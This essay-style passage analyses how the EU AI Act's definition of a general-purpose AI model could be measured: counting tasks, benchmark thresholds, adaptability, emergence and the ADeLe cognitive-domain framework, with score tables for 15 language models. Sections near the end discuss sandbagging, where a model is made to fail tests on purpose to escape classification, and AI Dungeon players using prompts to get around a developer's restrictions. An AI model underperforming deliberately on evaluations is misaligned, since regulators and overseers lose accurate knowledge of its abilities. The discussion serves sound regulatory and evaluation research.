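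El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare deciding how small a task should be with dividing labour in factories, where managers had to make the same decision before they could automate a task. They note that people can do many things without being able to state the rules they follow. A list of precisely specified tasks would therefore tend to leave out work that depends on judgement, and general-purpose models increasingly do such work.

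El-Mhamdi and colleagues lean towards the simpler measure of counting the functions that a system offers to outside users through its programming interface. A speech service with separate functions for transcribing, translating and identifying speakers would score three. This is easy to check, but it suits conventional software better than language models, because a chatbot's interface may have only one function, which takes in text and returns text. They accept that a language model would count as specialised if users could reach it only through a next-token function. That might be a reasonable use of "specialised" in software engineering, but it would exclude the models that the Act was most clearly meant to cover.

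Weighting tasks by their economic value does not help either. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft treated a system as "general" if it generated hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. They observe that the algorithms behind Google's advertising business would probably be far more general than language models by that measure.

A better rule might treat two activities as distinct only if success at one is a poor predictor of success at the other. Under this rule, the 552 translation tasks would count as far fewer, though perhaps more than one, because a model can be good at French and poor at Maltese. Applying the rule would require test results from many models. Burden and colleagues take a related approach, scoring broad abilities instead of listing tasks.

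In late 2022, Liebl and Klein asked start-ups in six EU countries whether their own AI systems were general-purpose (*AI Act Impact Survey*, 2022). The questionnaire gave the broad draft definition, with its vague list of "generally applicable functions" such as image recognition. Of the 112 companies that answered, about 50 (45 percent) said yes. Uuk and colleagues report that another 13 percent, or about 15 companies, were unsure.

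The draft's wording helps explain these answers. It gave examples of functions but set no minimum for how many a system needed or how well it had to perform them. A company that sold only image recognition could honestly answer yes. The final definition would exclude many of those products, but it still does not specify the size of a task.

The survey is weak evidence about how many systems were truly general. Liebl and Klein acknowledge that they reached only a fraction of Europe's AI start-ups (1,600 by one estimate) and did not control for how well respondents knew the Act. The organisations behind the survey also opposed the draft Act as too burdensome, so they had a reason to highlight how many companies it might cover.

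### Why a count needs a minimum standard

A count of the tasks a model can do means little unless the model does them reasonably well. Uuk and colleagues give the example of a rudimentary autocomplete system, like those that suggest the next word on a phone. Somebody could use it to write the rest of a complex report by accepting one suggestion after another. In some sense the system would be doing the task, and it could also translate, give legal advice and write poetry this way, but all of the results would be useless.

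The performance approach measures the quality of a model's work, usually with benchmarks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), a framework for describing progress towards human-level AI, similarly separates the depth of a system's capabilities (performance) from their breadth (generality). The Act requires some of each, since a general-purpose model has to be competent at a wide range of tasks.

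Moës's preferred definition would count a system as general-purpose if it scored above some percentage on a standard EU test of generality, which a European Benchmarking Institute would administer. Moës did not specify the percentage.

A single percentage can hide the difference between a broad model and a narrow one. Suppose that the test has 57 subjects, as MMLU does, and that guessing earns 25 percent. One model answers every question correctly in 20 subjects and guesses in the other 37. Its average is:

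(20 × 100 + 37 × 25) / 57 ≈ 51 percent

A model's average score on a benchmark doesn't show how many subjects it has mastered. On a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects and four options per question, a model that knows about a third of the subjects perfectly and guesses on the rest would average about 51 percent, the same as a model that scores 51 percent in every subject. To measure range, a regulator would have to set a minimum score for each subject and count how many the model passes. That count would again depend on how tasks are divided into subjects.

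The number of subjects a model passes also depends on the minimum score. With a minimum of 60 percent, the first model would pass 20 subjects and the second would pass none, but at 50 percent the second would pass all 57. The count for Gato's 604 tasks depends on the minimum too. Its developers reported how many tasks it performed at least half as well as an expert, and a stricter standard would have given a smaller number.

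A regulator could set the minimum in several places:

- Better than chance. This is the easiest standard to define and suits research on whether an ability exists at all, but a model that is right 30 percent of the time on questions with four options is not competent.
- As good as an average person. This works for everyday tasks such as summarising a letter. It works badly for translating Maltese, which the average person in most countries can't do.
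- As good as a professional. This fits many of the O\*NET tasks, but it would exclude models that people already find useful.
- Good enough that somebody who wanted the task done would use the result. This is probably closest to the ordinary meaning of "competently", but it depends on the stakes. People accept a rough translation of a restaurant menu and not of a medical record.

Uuk and colleagues think a satisfactory level can be set for each task, but they see several practical problems. Many published benchmarks go unused, and some measure their subject in misleading ways. They also cite HELM, a Stanford University project that evaluates language models on several measures at once, because accuracy alone leaves out other things that society values. The regulator would have to set a minimum for each additional measure.

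A test of generality only has to show whether a model is competent, so an old, easy benchmark can still be used, provided that developers haven't trained their models on the answers. Companies want tests that separate the best models, so a benchmark loses its value to them once every leading model scores near 100 percent.

### Learning tasks the model was not trained for

The adaptability approach covers what a model can learn as well as what it already does. *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) defines a general-purpose AI system by the variety of tasks it can do, either as it stands or after adaptation. At least some of them must be tasks for which nobody "intentionally and specifically trained" it.

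The last condition is meant to separate two kinds of versatility, which the group explains in *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, an article on the OECD's AI website. A company can bundle many single-purpose systems into one product, such as a voice assistant with separate components for weather, music and timers. Such a product can do only what its developers prepared it for, whereas a language model can also do other things. For example, Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) notes that GPT-3 unexpectedly turned out to be able to write simple computer programs.

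Developers and users can adapt a model in three main ways, which demand different amounts of work:

1. **Instructions.** The user describes the task in words, for example "sort these complaints by how urgent they are". Researchers call this zero-shot learning, because the model sees no worked examples. Its parameters do not change.
2. **Examples in the prompt.** The user includes a few complaints that are already sorted, followed by a new one. This is few-shot learning. The parameters again stay the same, and the model loses the examples when the conversation ends.
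3. **Further training.** A developer fine-tunes the model on perhaps thousands of sorted complaints, which changes its parameters permanently.

Uuk and colleagues suggest using zero-shot and few-shot ability to identify general-purpose models. A regulator could invent new tasks, give the model instructions and a few examples, and check whether it meets a minimum standard. The regulator would not need a complete list of tasks, and developers could not train for the test in advance. This is much better than a fixed list, although the regulator would still have to choose tasks that are different enough from one another.

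The ability to learn a task through further training is a much weaker sign of generality, because almost any neural network can be retrained to do something else. A developer could retrain the Commission's hypothetical transcription model to recognise birdsong or faulty engines. Moës's phrase "without substantial modification" rules out unlimited retraining but sets no threshold for what counts as substantial. A regulator could set the limit at, for example, 1 percent of the original training compute, which is about what fine-tuning usually adds, according to Heim and Koessler. Even then, a model that needs separate training for every task resembles a family of narrow models more than a general one.

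Giving a model instructions unrelated to a product's purpose can reveal abilities that the product hides. AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game, ran on a version of GPT-3 that its makers had customised for the game. Uuk and colleagues describe how players wrote prompts that gave them access to GPT-3's other capabilities. A regulator who looked only at the game's intended use would have missed the many other tasks the model could do.

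*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) treats a general-purpose model as still general-purpose after a developer has fine-tuned it to make one kind of prediction, because it still relies on the broad internal representation it acquired in its original training. This is sensible for cases like AI Dungeon, but less convincing if the developer has replaced the part of the model that produces text with one that can only output a risk score. The representation may still be there, but nobody can use it for other tasks without rebuilding the model. The Act's criterion is what a model is capable of performing, so testing the model is safer than relying on which model it was derived from.

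The condition about untrained tasks has become harder to apply since 2022. Developers first train language models to predict text, with almost no training for specific tasks. They then train the models extensively on following instructions, coding, mathematics and using software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that recent improvements had come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from larger models alone. If a developer deliberately trained a model on a thousand different tasks, a regulator would have fewer untrained tasks to find, but the model would hardly be less general. Checking the condition also requires detailed knowledge of the training data, which outsiders seldom have.

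Legislators considered adaptability but did not make it a separate requirement. Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Trilogues* (2023), a set of recommendations for the final negotiations, proposed covering systems that people can use for, or adapt to, many different tasks, even ones that the original developers did not have in mind. Article 3(63) does not mention adapting a model or tasks it was not trained on, although some US definitions refer to adaptability. The final text requires that the model be capable of performing the tasks competently. A task the model can do as it stands, by following new instructions, easily fits that wording, but one it can do only after weeks of retraining fits much less well.

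There is some evidence that adaptability depends on training compute. Wei and colleagues report experiments in which developers fine-tuned language models on a mixture of tasks, each phrased as an instruction, and then tested them on tasks outside the mixture. The fine-tuning made models worse at these new tasks if their original training had used 7 × 10^21 FLOP or less, and improved them only at about 10^23 FLOP. Asking models to write out their reasoning step by step also began to help at around 10^23 FLOP.

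The Commission's threshold is also 10^23 FLOP, and these results are more relevant to generality than its list of eight small commercial models. But they come from a few families of models built by 2022. Wei and colleagues note that another group soon achieved similar instruction-following in smaller models with a different design, and they expect better data to lower the scale at which abilities appear. The results support the idea that models need a lot of training before they adapt well, but they do not show that the amount is still 10^23 FLOP.

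### Abilities that appear as models grow

Wei and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. To look for emergent abilities, researchers test models of several sizes and plot their scores against training compute. For an emergent ability, the scores stay near random guessing over a wide range of sizes, then rise well above it. Because the early part of the curve is flat, extending it would not predict the rise.

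The scale at which this happened varied enormously:

| Ability | Model | Training compute at which it appeared (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers after training to write intermediate steps | LaMDA | 8.9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Answering MMLU questions, averaged over 57 topics | GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 |
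| Judging what a word means in context | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The largest figure is about 28,000 times the smallest. If a model acquires its abilities at such different levels of compute, no single compute threshold can mark when it becomes general.

The last row also shows that a failure can mislead developers about the limits of a model's design. The largest GPT-3 could not do the word-meaning task, and its developers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault. Google's later model PaLM, which had the same general type of design but three times as many parameters, did better than chance.

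Uuk and colleagues considered emergence relevant to generality because developers cannot confine a system to a fixed set of tasks if they do not know what it will be able to do. A model would meet this criterion if it had developed abilities its developers did not foresee, or seemed likely to. Uuk and colleagues thought emergence was generally a good sign that a system is general-purpose, though they acknowledged that its absence proves little and that most of the evidence came from language models.

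#### The objection about metrics

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jumps come from how researchers keep score. Suppose a model has to give a five-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If its chance of getting each digit right is *p*, and errors are independent, its chance of getting full credit is *p*^5. As *p* rises steadily, the score behaves very differently:

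| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The model improved throughout, but the right-hand column shows almost no progress and then a steep climb. Quanta Magazine reports that when Schaeffer and colleagues used measures that gave partial credit, they found that larger models produced gradually more accurate sequences of digits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes how any test that turns a continuous score into a pass or a fail can make smooth progress look sudden.

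Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-bench tasks, the models' loss was improving at sizes where their scores were still close to random. But they did not think scoring fully explained the jumps in performance, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to choose among a few options, rather than produce a long answer that could be partly right.

Later work supports a middle position. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites research by Du and colleagues, who compared models by loss, a measure of their error in predicting training data, instead of by size. Performance on some tasks began to rise only when loss fell to a certain level, even when performance was measured on a continuous scale.

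*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how abilities appear as small language models are trained. The researchers used models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten copies of each that started from different random values. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. At the two largest sizes, all ten copies learned it, while some copies of the smaller models never did. The researchers measured the probability that each model gave to the correct answer, which is a continuous quantity. It stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved version and the next.

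The researchers also traced the change to the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it uses when it predicts the next one. Just as the ability appeared, several heads switched from spreading their attention evenly to focusing on the relevant tokens. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version could largely do the task too. In these cases the jump was a real change inside the model, not a product of scoring. But the models were tiny by current standards, and the tasks were much simpler than drafting a contract.

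By November 2026, the debate had moved from whether emergence is real to which cases of it are real. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. It is still unknown which jumps in behaviour reflect a genuine change in a model's internal mechanisms. Forecasting is also immature, since nearly all the proposed warning signs come from studies of training runs whose outcome was already known. In one exception, researchers fine-tuned small models on a task and could predict whether models with up to four times as much training compute would have the ability. That range is useful but short, given that the two GPT-3 arithmetic abilities in the table were 13 times apart in training compute.

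#### What emergence can contribute to classification

The dispute over whether models gain abilities smoothly or suddenly matters less for the legal definition than for when developers can know a model's range of tasks. The Act requires competence, and a model that gets four out of five digits right in a sum cannot add competently, whether its progress was smooth or sudden. If progress were smooth on some measurable scale, developers could predict the range of tasks before training.

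Emergence is also a poor sign of breadth, because the clearest examples of sudden learning come from extremely narrow networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes networks trained only on modular arithmetic, the kind used for telling the time on a clock. These networks memorise their training examples, do little better than chance on new ones for a long period, and then fairly quickly learn to answer the new ones correctly too. Researchers call this grokking.

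Those networks improved with longer training rather than greater size, so they do not strictly meet Wei and colleagues' definition, but they still show that an abrupt gain in ability does not imply a wide range of tasks. An emergence test would also require comparing models of several sizes, which a company with only one model could not do. Emergence alone should therefore not qualify a model as general-purpose, although Uuk and colleagues proposed that any one of their four approaches be sufficient. Emergence is still useful as a warning that a list of a model's known tasks may be incomplete and that results from a smaller version may not apply to a larger one.

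### Timing, cost and deliberate failure

Task range is the closest of the criteria considered so far to the wording of Article 3(63). A task test would distinguish the Commission's transcription model from its chatbot-style text model within an hour, and would classify a small distilled model with many abilities as general-purpose.

Unlike compute, task range is known only after training. This delay is tolerable for duties that start when a model reaches the market, since any serious developer tests a product before selling it. It is more of a problem for a company deciding whether to train a model or how much to budget for compliance. Task range can also change after release if later training or extra computation at the time of use gives the model new abilities. A test from the previous year may then be out of date, while the compute of the original training run stays the same.

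Testing can take a lot of time, depending on what it is meant to prove. Suppose a regulator wrote 20 questions for each of the 19,500 O\*NET task statements, and an expert needed five minutes to grade each answer. Grading one model would take 32,500 hours, or about 19 years of full-time work. Automated grading would greatly reduce this, but people would still have to write the questions and check the grading.

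Showing that a model is general costs far less than showing that it is narrow, because the tester can stop once the model passes enough tasks. If the cut-off is ten, a dozen well-chosen tasks might suffice. To show that a model is narrow, the tester has to rule out all the other tasks. This is easy for a model that only transcribes speech, for example, because it does not respond to instructions at all, but hard for one that accepts written instructions and follows most of them badly. Companies whose models are near the boundary would bear most of the expense, and many of them are small.

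Uuk and colleagues warn that a developer can also make a model fail tasks on purpose. If the cut-off were ten tasks, a company could train its model to refuse everything except nine tasks that its customers pay for. Reducing the training compute instead would make the model worse at those nine tasks too.

A careful test would expose some of these tricks. AI Dungeon players got around one developer's restrictions using only well-chosen prompts, and a regulator could fine-tune the model briefly to see whether a missing ability returns. If brief training on a few examples restores fluent translation, the model probably had the ability all along. But the regulator would need considerable access to the model, and would first have to suspect that an ability was hidden. A developer that submits its own test results could leave out the tasks the model does well.

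## Measuring ability across cognitive domains

In their 2025 study for the Joint Research Centre, Burden and colleagues measure a few cognitive domains, which are mental abilities that many tasks draw on. For example, translating a contract and summarising a medical report both depend on understanding and producing text. If a model is competent in several domains, they infer that it can do a wide range of tasks. This avoids much of the difficulty of counting tasks, which requires a regulator to decide first how broad a task is. The study is outside advice and does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

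Their procedure has four steps:

1. Decide exactly what to test, including the model's modalities and any tools it may use.
2. Exclude models that cannot receive instructions for flexible tasks. The instructions can be written, spoken or given as a few worked examples.
3. Test the remaining models in four domains.
4. Combine the four scores into a single decision.

The second step removes many narrow models without testing their ability. It would remove the Commission's hypothetical transcription, chess and weather models, because users cannot ask them to do anything else.

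### From fourteen abilities to four

The list of abilities comes from psychology. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of intelligence arranges human mental abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, 10 broad abilities below it and more than 70 narrow ones at the bottom. In 2021, Tolan and colleagues drew on such theories to list 14 abilities that apply to AI as well as to people. Burden and colleagues keep four of them:

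- **Attention and search:** focusing on relevant information and finding items that meet given criteria.
- **Comprehension and compositional expression:** understanding language or other meaningful content, and expressing ideas.
- **Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction:** generalising from examples and learning from instructions or demonstrations.
- **Quantitative and logical reasoning:** using numbers and rules to solve problems and reach new conclusions.

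Burden and colleagues leave out memory, vision, hearing, planning, communication, emotional self-control, navigation, physical interaction, understanding other minds, and metacognition (judging what one does and does not know). They explain only one of these omissions in any detail, noting that a model doesn't need to control a body to do many of the demanding tasks people associate with general-purpose AI. They shortened the list mainly to reduce the work for developers, and they accept that a different selection may be defensible.

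### How ADeLe produces a score

In their Joint Research Centre study, Burden and colleagues recommend testing the four domains with ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method, and Burden and all three colleagues also co-wrote that paper.

The method starts by rating how much of a given ability each test question requires. This rating, called the demand level, runs from 0 (none) to 5 or more. A logic puzzle about which groups overlap might be level 4 for logical reasoning but level 0 for understanding other minds. A rubric describes each level and gives three example questions.

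Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks on 18 rubrics. Five people also rated a sample of the questions and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with that consensus at 0.86 on average, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

The 18 rubrics cover more than the four domains. Five concern knowledge, such as natural science or everyday facts. Two others concern features that make a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten simple additions are harder to get completely right than one because there are more chances to slip, but the arithmetic is no more advanced.

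Once the questions have ratings, testers can score a model in a domain as follows:

1. The model answers the whole set of questions. One pass is enough for every domain.
2. For each demand level in the domain, the testers keep only questions that place no higher demand on any other ability. This prevents a question about obscure chemistry from counting mainly as a test of logic.
3. They calculate the share of correct answers at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results.
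4. The model's score is the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

A model with a score of 4 in logical reasoning therefore gets about half of the level 4 questions right, more at level 3 and fewer at level 5. The AI Act requires competence, which such a score only weakly guarantees. Two models could both score 4 even if one answers 95 percent of level 2 questions correctly and the other only 70 percent. A regulator who cared about reliability could instead use the same curve to set the score at the level where a model succeeds 90 percent of the time.

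### Why Burden and colleagues reject benchmark averages

Burden and colleagues reject the simpler method of averaging a model's accuracy over several benchmarks, because benchmarks vary in difficulty and the average depends on which ones the tester picks. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B correctly answered 62 percent of about 3,800 questions in a set that mainly tested knowledge of natural science. If testers repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40 percent. Its ADeLe score of 4.3 would not change, because repeating questions does not alter the share it gets right at each difficulty level.

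Guessing also distorts average scores, because a guess is more likely to be right on a yes-or-no question than on one with four options. Benchmarks also often test abilities their designers didn't intend to test. Zhou and colleagues found that a benchmark based on a civil service exam, intended to test logical reasoning, also relies considerably on several other abilities.

Comparing a model with the average person doesn't show what share of people it outperforms. Suppose that people average 50 percent on two tests, and a model scores 37.5 percent on both. On the first test, everybody scores 50 percent, so the model does worse than every person. On the second, people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so the model beats more than a third of them. Burden and colleagues therefore want to know the distribution of human results as well as the average.

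One proposal is to calibrate each demand level to the share of people who can answer a question at that level. About 1 person in 10 would succeed at level 1, 1 in 100 at level 2, and 1 in 1,000 at level 3. This would give the levels a meaning outside AI research and make a level in one domain comparable to the same level in another. It would also help a regulator explain what counts as competent.

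Human testing is expensive at the upper levels. To confirm directly that only 1 person in 100,000 can answer a question, researchers would need to test about 100,000 people. Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on a few hundred questions of moderate difficulty per domain, then using a statistical curve to estimate results for harder ones. Researchers could also recruit experts for the hardest questions, which would at least show that somebody can answer them.

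The result also depends on who the model is compared with. Graduates will find a science question easier than the general public does, so a model looks weaker when compared with graduates. Burden and colleagues recommend screening participants for education and experience and giving everyone the same instructions, but they do not choose a single reference group.

### Combining four scores into one decision

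Burden and colleagues consider two kinds of rule. A regulator could average the domain scores and compare the result with a threshold, or set a threshold for each domain and count how many the model passes. Suppose that a model scores 5 in three domains and 1 in the fourth, and that the threshold is 4:

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (5 + 5 + 5 + 1) / 4 | 4.0 | General-purpose |
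| Geometric mean | (5 × 5 × 5 × 1)^(1/4) | 3.34 | Not general-purpose |
| Harmonic mean | 4 / (1/5 + 1/5 + 1/5 + 1/1) | 2.5 | Not general-purpose |
| At least three of four domains | 5, 5 and 5 pass | 3 passes | General-purpose |
| All four domains | 1 fails | 3 passes | Not general-purpose |

With an arithmetic mean, a high score in one domain can fully make up for a low score in another. The geometric mean penalises an uneven profile more, and the harmonic mean penalises it most. Burden and colleagues suggest using the geometric or harmonic mean if a regulator wants to be cautious about calling models general-purpose.

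They think the arithmetic mean may be reasonable because it is the simplest and gave almost the same results as the others in their trial. But it lets depth substitute for breadth, which the Act does not. The scale has no upper limit, so a model could in principle average 4.0 by scoring 8 in two domains and 0, meaning no measurable ability, in the other two. A model that scored 3.9 in every domain would fail, despite being much broader.

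Counting the domains a model passes is closer to the Act's wording, because a domain counts only if the model is competent in it. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring about three of the four domains, because even the best models have occasional blind spots. But this conflicts with their description of the four as a minimum set of necessary abilities, which implies that a model that fails any one of them should not qualify.

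A three-of-four rule also treats the domains as interchangeable. A model that scores 1 in comprehension and expression would struggle to understand most requests, whatever its scores in the other domains. A score of 1 in quantitative and logical reasoning would limit a model less, because it might still translate, edit and summarise text.

### The trial on 15 language models

Burden and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models that Zhou and colleagues had already tested. The results date from 2025, and developers have since replaced these models with much stronger ones. The models labelled "R1 distilled" are small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model, R1.

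| Model | Parameters | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | undisclosed | 5.33 | 5.26 | 5.19 |
| OpenAI o1-mini | undisclosed | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.40 |
| R1 distilled 32B | 32 billion | 4.40 | 4.37 | 4.34 |
| R1 distilled 14B | 14 billion | 4.13 | 4.11 | 4.09 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | 3.90 | 3.87 | 3.84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |
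| R1 distilled 7B | 7 billion | 3.68 | 3.66 | 3.64 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 90 billion | 3.63 | 3.60 | 3.58 |
| R1 distilled 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 2.85 | 2.83 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 11 billion | 2.63 | 2.61 | 2.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 billion | 2.35 | 2.33 | 2.32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | undisclosed | 2.30 | 2.28 | 2.26 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 billion | 1.61 | 1.59 | 1.56 |
| Davinci-002 | 175 billion | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
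| Babbage-002 | 1.3 billion | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The three averages hardly differ, because most of the models were about equally strong in every domain. At each threshold (3.0, 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5), all three averages classify the same models as general-purpose. The choice of threshold matters far more, with eight models passing at 3.0 or 3.5, four at 4.0, and only o1 at 4.5.

Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to the authorities but favour 4.0. They write that it "aligns well with regulatory expectations" and appears to capture models that users or experts intuitively consider general-purpose, giving GPT-4o as the example. But in their own table GPT-4o scores at most 3.90 and so fails. Llama 3.1 405B also fails, while the distilled model with 14 billion parameters passes.

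A threshold of 4.0 is also hard to reconcile with the Act. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which powered ChatGPT in 2023, scored only 2.30, yet people were already using it to draft letters, explain homework and write code when legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023. A test that excludes it is closer to a measure of excellence than of generality. Burden and colleagues used thresholds between 3 and 4 in their experiment partly "to limit the number of AI models" that would qualify. That is a reason to set a high threshold, but it doesn't show that the excluded models are narrow.

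The results suggest that a threshold between 2.85 and 3.63 would be less arbitrary. No model has an arithmetic mean in that range, so any threshold within it gives the same classification, and small measurement errors would seldom change it. At a threshold of 4.0, by contrast, GPT-4o fails by 0.10 and the 14-billion-parameter model passes by 0.13. However, the gap may only reflect which 15 models Zhou and colleagues chose, and a threshold there would exclude GPT-3.5 Turbo.

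A more serious limitation is that the trial included no narrow models. All 15 were language models trained on broad collections of text, so the trial shows how the method ranks such models but not whether it separates them from specialised ones. The difficult cases would be models that accept instructions but are strong in only one or two domains, such as a language model trained almost entirely on mathematics. The choice between averages, which did not matter for the balanced models in the trial, would matter for these uneven ones.

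ADeLe may not measure uneven models accurately. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* (2026), an analysis from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, points out that a weakness in one ability can lower the score in another. Suppose a model's true levels are 5 in logical reasoning and 1 in comprehension. It may fail a question that requires level 4 logic and level 3 comprehension only because it misunderstands the wording. The method counts this as a failure of logic, since logic is the higher demand, and leaves the question out of the comprehension score. The invented model with scores of 5, 5, 5 and 1 would therefore probably score below 5 in its strong domains.

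### Measured ability compared with training compute

These models rank differently by training compute than by measured ability. By the estimate C ≈ 6ND, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 29 times as much compute to train as the 14-billion-parameter distilled model if both used the same amount of data, yet the smaller model scores 0.40 higher. Distillation explains much of this result, since the estimate leaves out the teacher model's compute.

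Within one family of models, larger versions score higher. The Llama models' scores rise steadily from 1.61 at 1 billion parameters to 3.73 at 405 billion, but the gains shrink, with only 0.10 added between 90 and 405 billion. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) report the same pattern for nearly all 18 scales in both the Llama and the distilled family, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper.

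Burden and colleagues also plot the domain scores against training compute, but the axis appears to be wrong. Its labels run from 10^19 to 10^22 FLOP. If Llama 3.1 405B took 10^22 FLOP to train, the formula implies that Meta used this much data:

D = 10^22 / (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 4.1 × 10^9 tokens

Four billion tokens is implausibly few for such a large model. Model C on the Commission's list, with only 0.6 billion parameters, was trained on almost 9,000 times as many. The largest point on the plot could lie somewhat beyond the last label, but even 10^23 FLOP would mean only 41 billion tokens. With a more realistic 10 trillion tokens each, the Llama models would range from about 6 × 10^22 to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the axis values are probably too low by a factor of roughly a thousand.

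The error does not affect the ability scores. If it is about the same for every model, the plot still shows fairly well how ability rises with compute. But the plot is unsuitable for judging the Commission's threshold of 10^23 FLOP. A reader who took the compute values on the axis as correct would conclude that models with strong scores in all four domains fall below the threshold, and that the Commission had set it far too high.

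The Commission's criterion and the framework can also give different results for a whole model. Davinci-002 generates language, and with 175 billion parameters it would exceed 10^23 FLOP after training on only about 95 billion tokens. It almost certainly meets the Commission's criterion, but its score of 0.90 is below every threshold that Burden and colleagues discuss.

Neither result is clearly right. Davinci-002 was not trained to follow instructions, and Zhou and colleagues observe that such models often repeat a question instead of answering it. The low score therefore partly reflects how the testers asked the questions. A user who gave the model a few worked examples first, or a developer who fine-tuned it, might get much better results.

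Like task range, measured ability is known only after training, but the cost of testing is moderate. The questions need annotating only once, and automated graders can mark the answers. In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues describe a shorter set of 6,179 questions that gives nearly the same ability profiles. A company with a text model could run this set without hiring experts, although calibrating the scales against human results would cost extra.

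Deliberate failure, which Burden and colleagues call sandbagging, is a greater concern, as it is for task tests. They recommend running tests in controlled environments with restricted access. This makes the questions harder to recognise or prepare for, but a developer could still weaken the model in a whole domain.

The harmonic mean helps prevent narrow models from being misclassified as general-purpose, but it also makes it easier for developers of general models to avoid that classification by suppressing one ability. Suppose a model scores 5 in each of four domains, and its developer suppresses one ability until that score falls to 1. With a threshold of 4, the model still passes under the arithmetic mean or a three-of-four rule. It fails under the harmonic mean, even though its other three scores haven't changed.

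### Whether four domains represent a wide range of tasks

The Act's criterion concerns tasks, so the framework needs evidence that abilities predict performance on tasks that testers did not include. Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence by training a program for each language model to predict, from the demand ratings, which questions the model would answer correctly. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that the program rates a question the model got right as more likely to be answered correctly than one it got wrong. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

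The average AUROC was 0.84 when the program had already seen questions from the same tasks, 0.81 for new tasks, and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. This is good evidence that the scales measure something that carries over to other tasks, though the predictions get worse as the questions become less familiar. Even on familiar tasks, the AUROC was 0.85 or higher for only 5 of the 15 models, so Burden and colleagues somewhat overstate the results when they write that ADeLe routinely reached that level. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the *Nature* paper, gives an accuracy of about 88 percent for models such as GPT-4o, but this may be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 rather than the share of predictions that were right.

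These predictions used all 18 demand scales and a measure of how hard each question is to guess, so they do not show that the four chosen domains are enough. The *Nature* supplement identifies six of these features as the most useful for prediction:

- knowing the limits of one's own knowledge;
- how hard the answer is to guess;
- knowledge of formal sciences, such as mathematics and computer science;
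- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- logical reasoning;
- identifying relevant information.

Only conceptualisation and logical reasoning belong to the four domains. Two of the others are parts of metacognition, which Burden and colleagues left out. Attention and comprehension can still be important even though they are not on the list. Almost every task needs some comprehension, so comprehension may explain little about why a model succeeds on one question and fails on another.

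Leaving out knowledge changes how some models rank. GPT-4o answered 71.3 percent of all the ADeLe questions correctly and the 14-billion-parameter distilled model 69.8 percent, but the distilled model has the higher average over the four domains. Similarly, Llama 3.2 90B answered 64.5 percent correctly and the 7-billion-parameter distilled model 55.5 percent, but the distilled model has a slightly higher average.

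Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, whereas training a model to reason step by step improves logic and abstraction. The choice of domains therefore favours small reasoning models over large ones that know more. This matters because the four domains leave out knowledge, which tasks such as explaining a tax rule or identifying a plant disease require as well as reasoning. A regulator could easily add one or more of the knowledge scales as a fifth domain. Accuracy over the whole test would not be a neutral alternative, because it depends on the mix of questions.

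The four domains also overlap. Zhou and colleagues found that ADeLe questions that demand more conceptualisation also tend to demand more logical reasoning, and this was one of the strongest correlations they found. The correlation may come from the benchmarks they used rather than the abilities themselves. But as long as the tests overlap in this way, a model that is good at logic puzzles can pass two of the four domains largely through one ability.

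High levels of verbal expression are also hard to measure, because most benchmarks ask for short factual answers and so few ADeLe questions demand much expression. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes a similar problem in a related set of 19,535 questions. Every question requires some language ability, but 97 percent require only level 1 or 2. A regulator who set a threshold of level 4 for expression would be relying on very few relevant questions.

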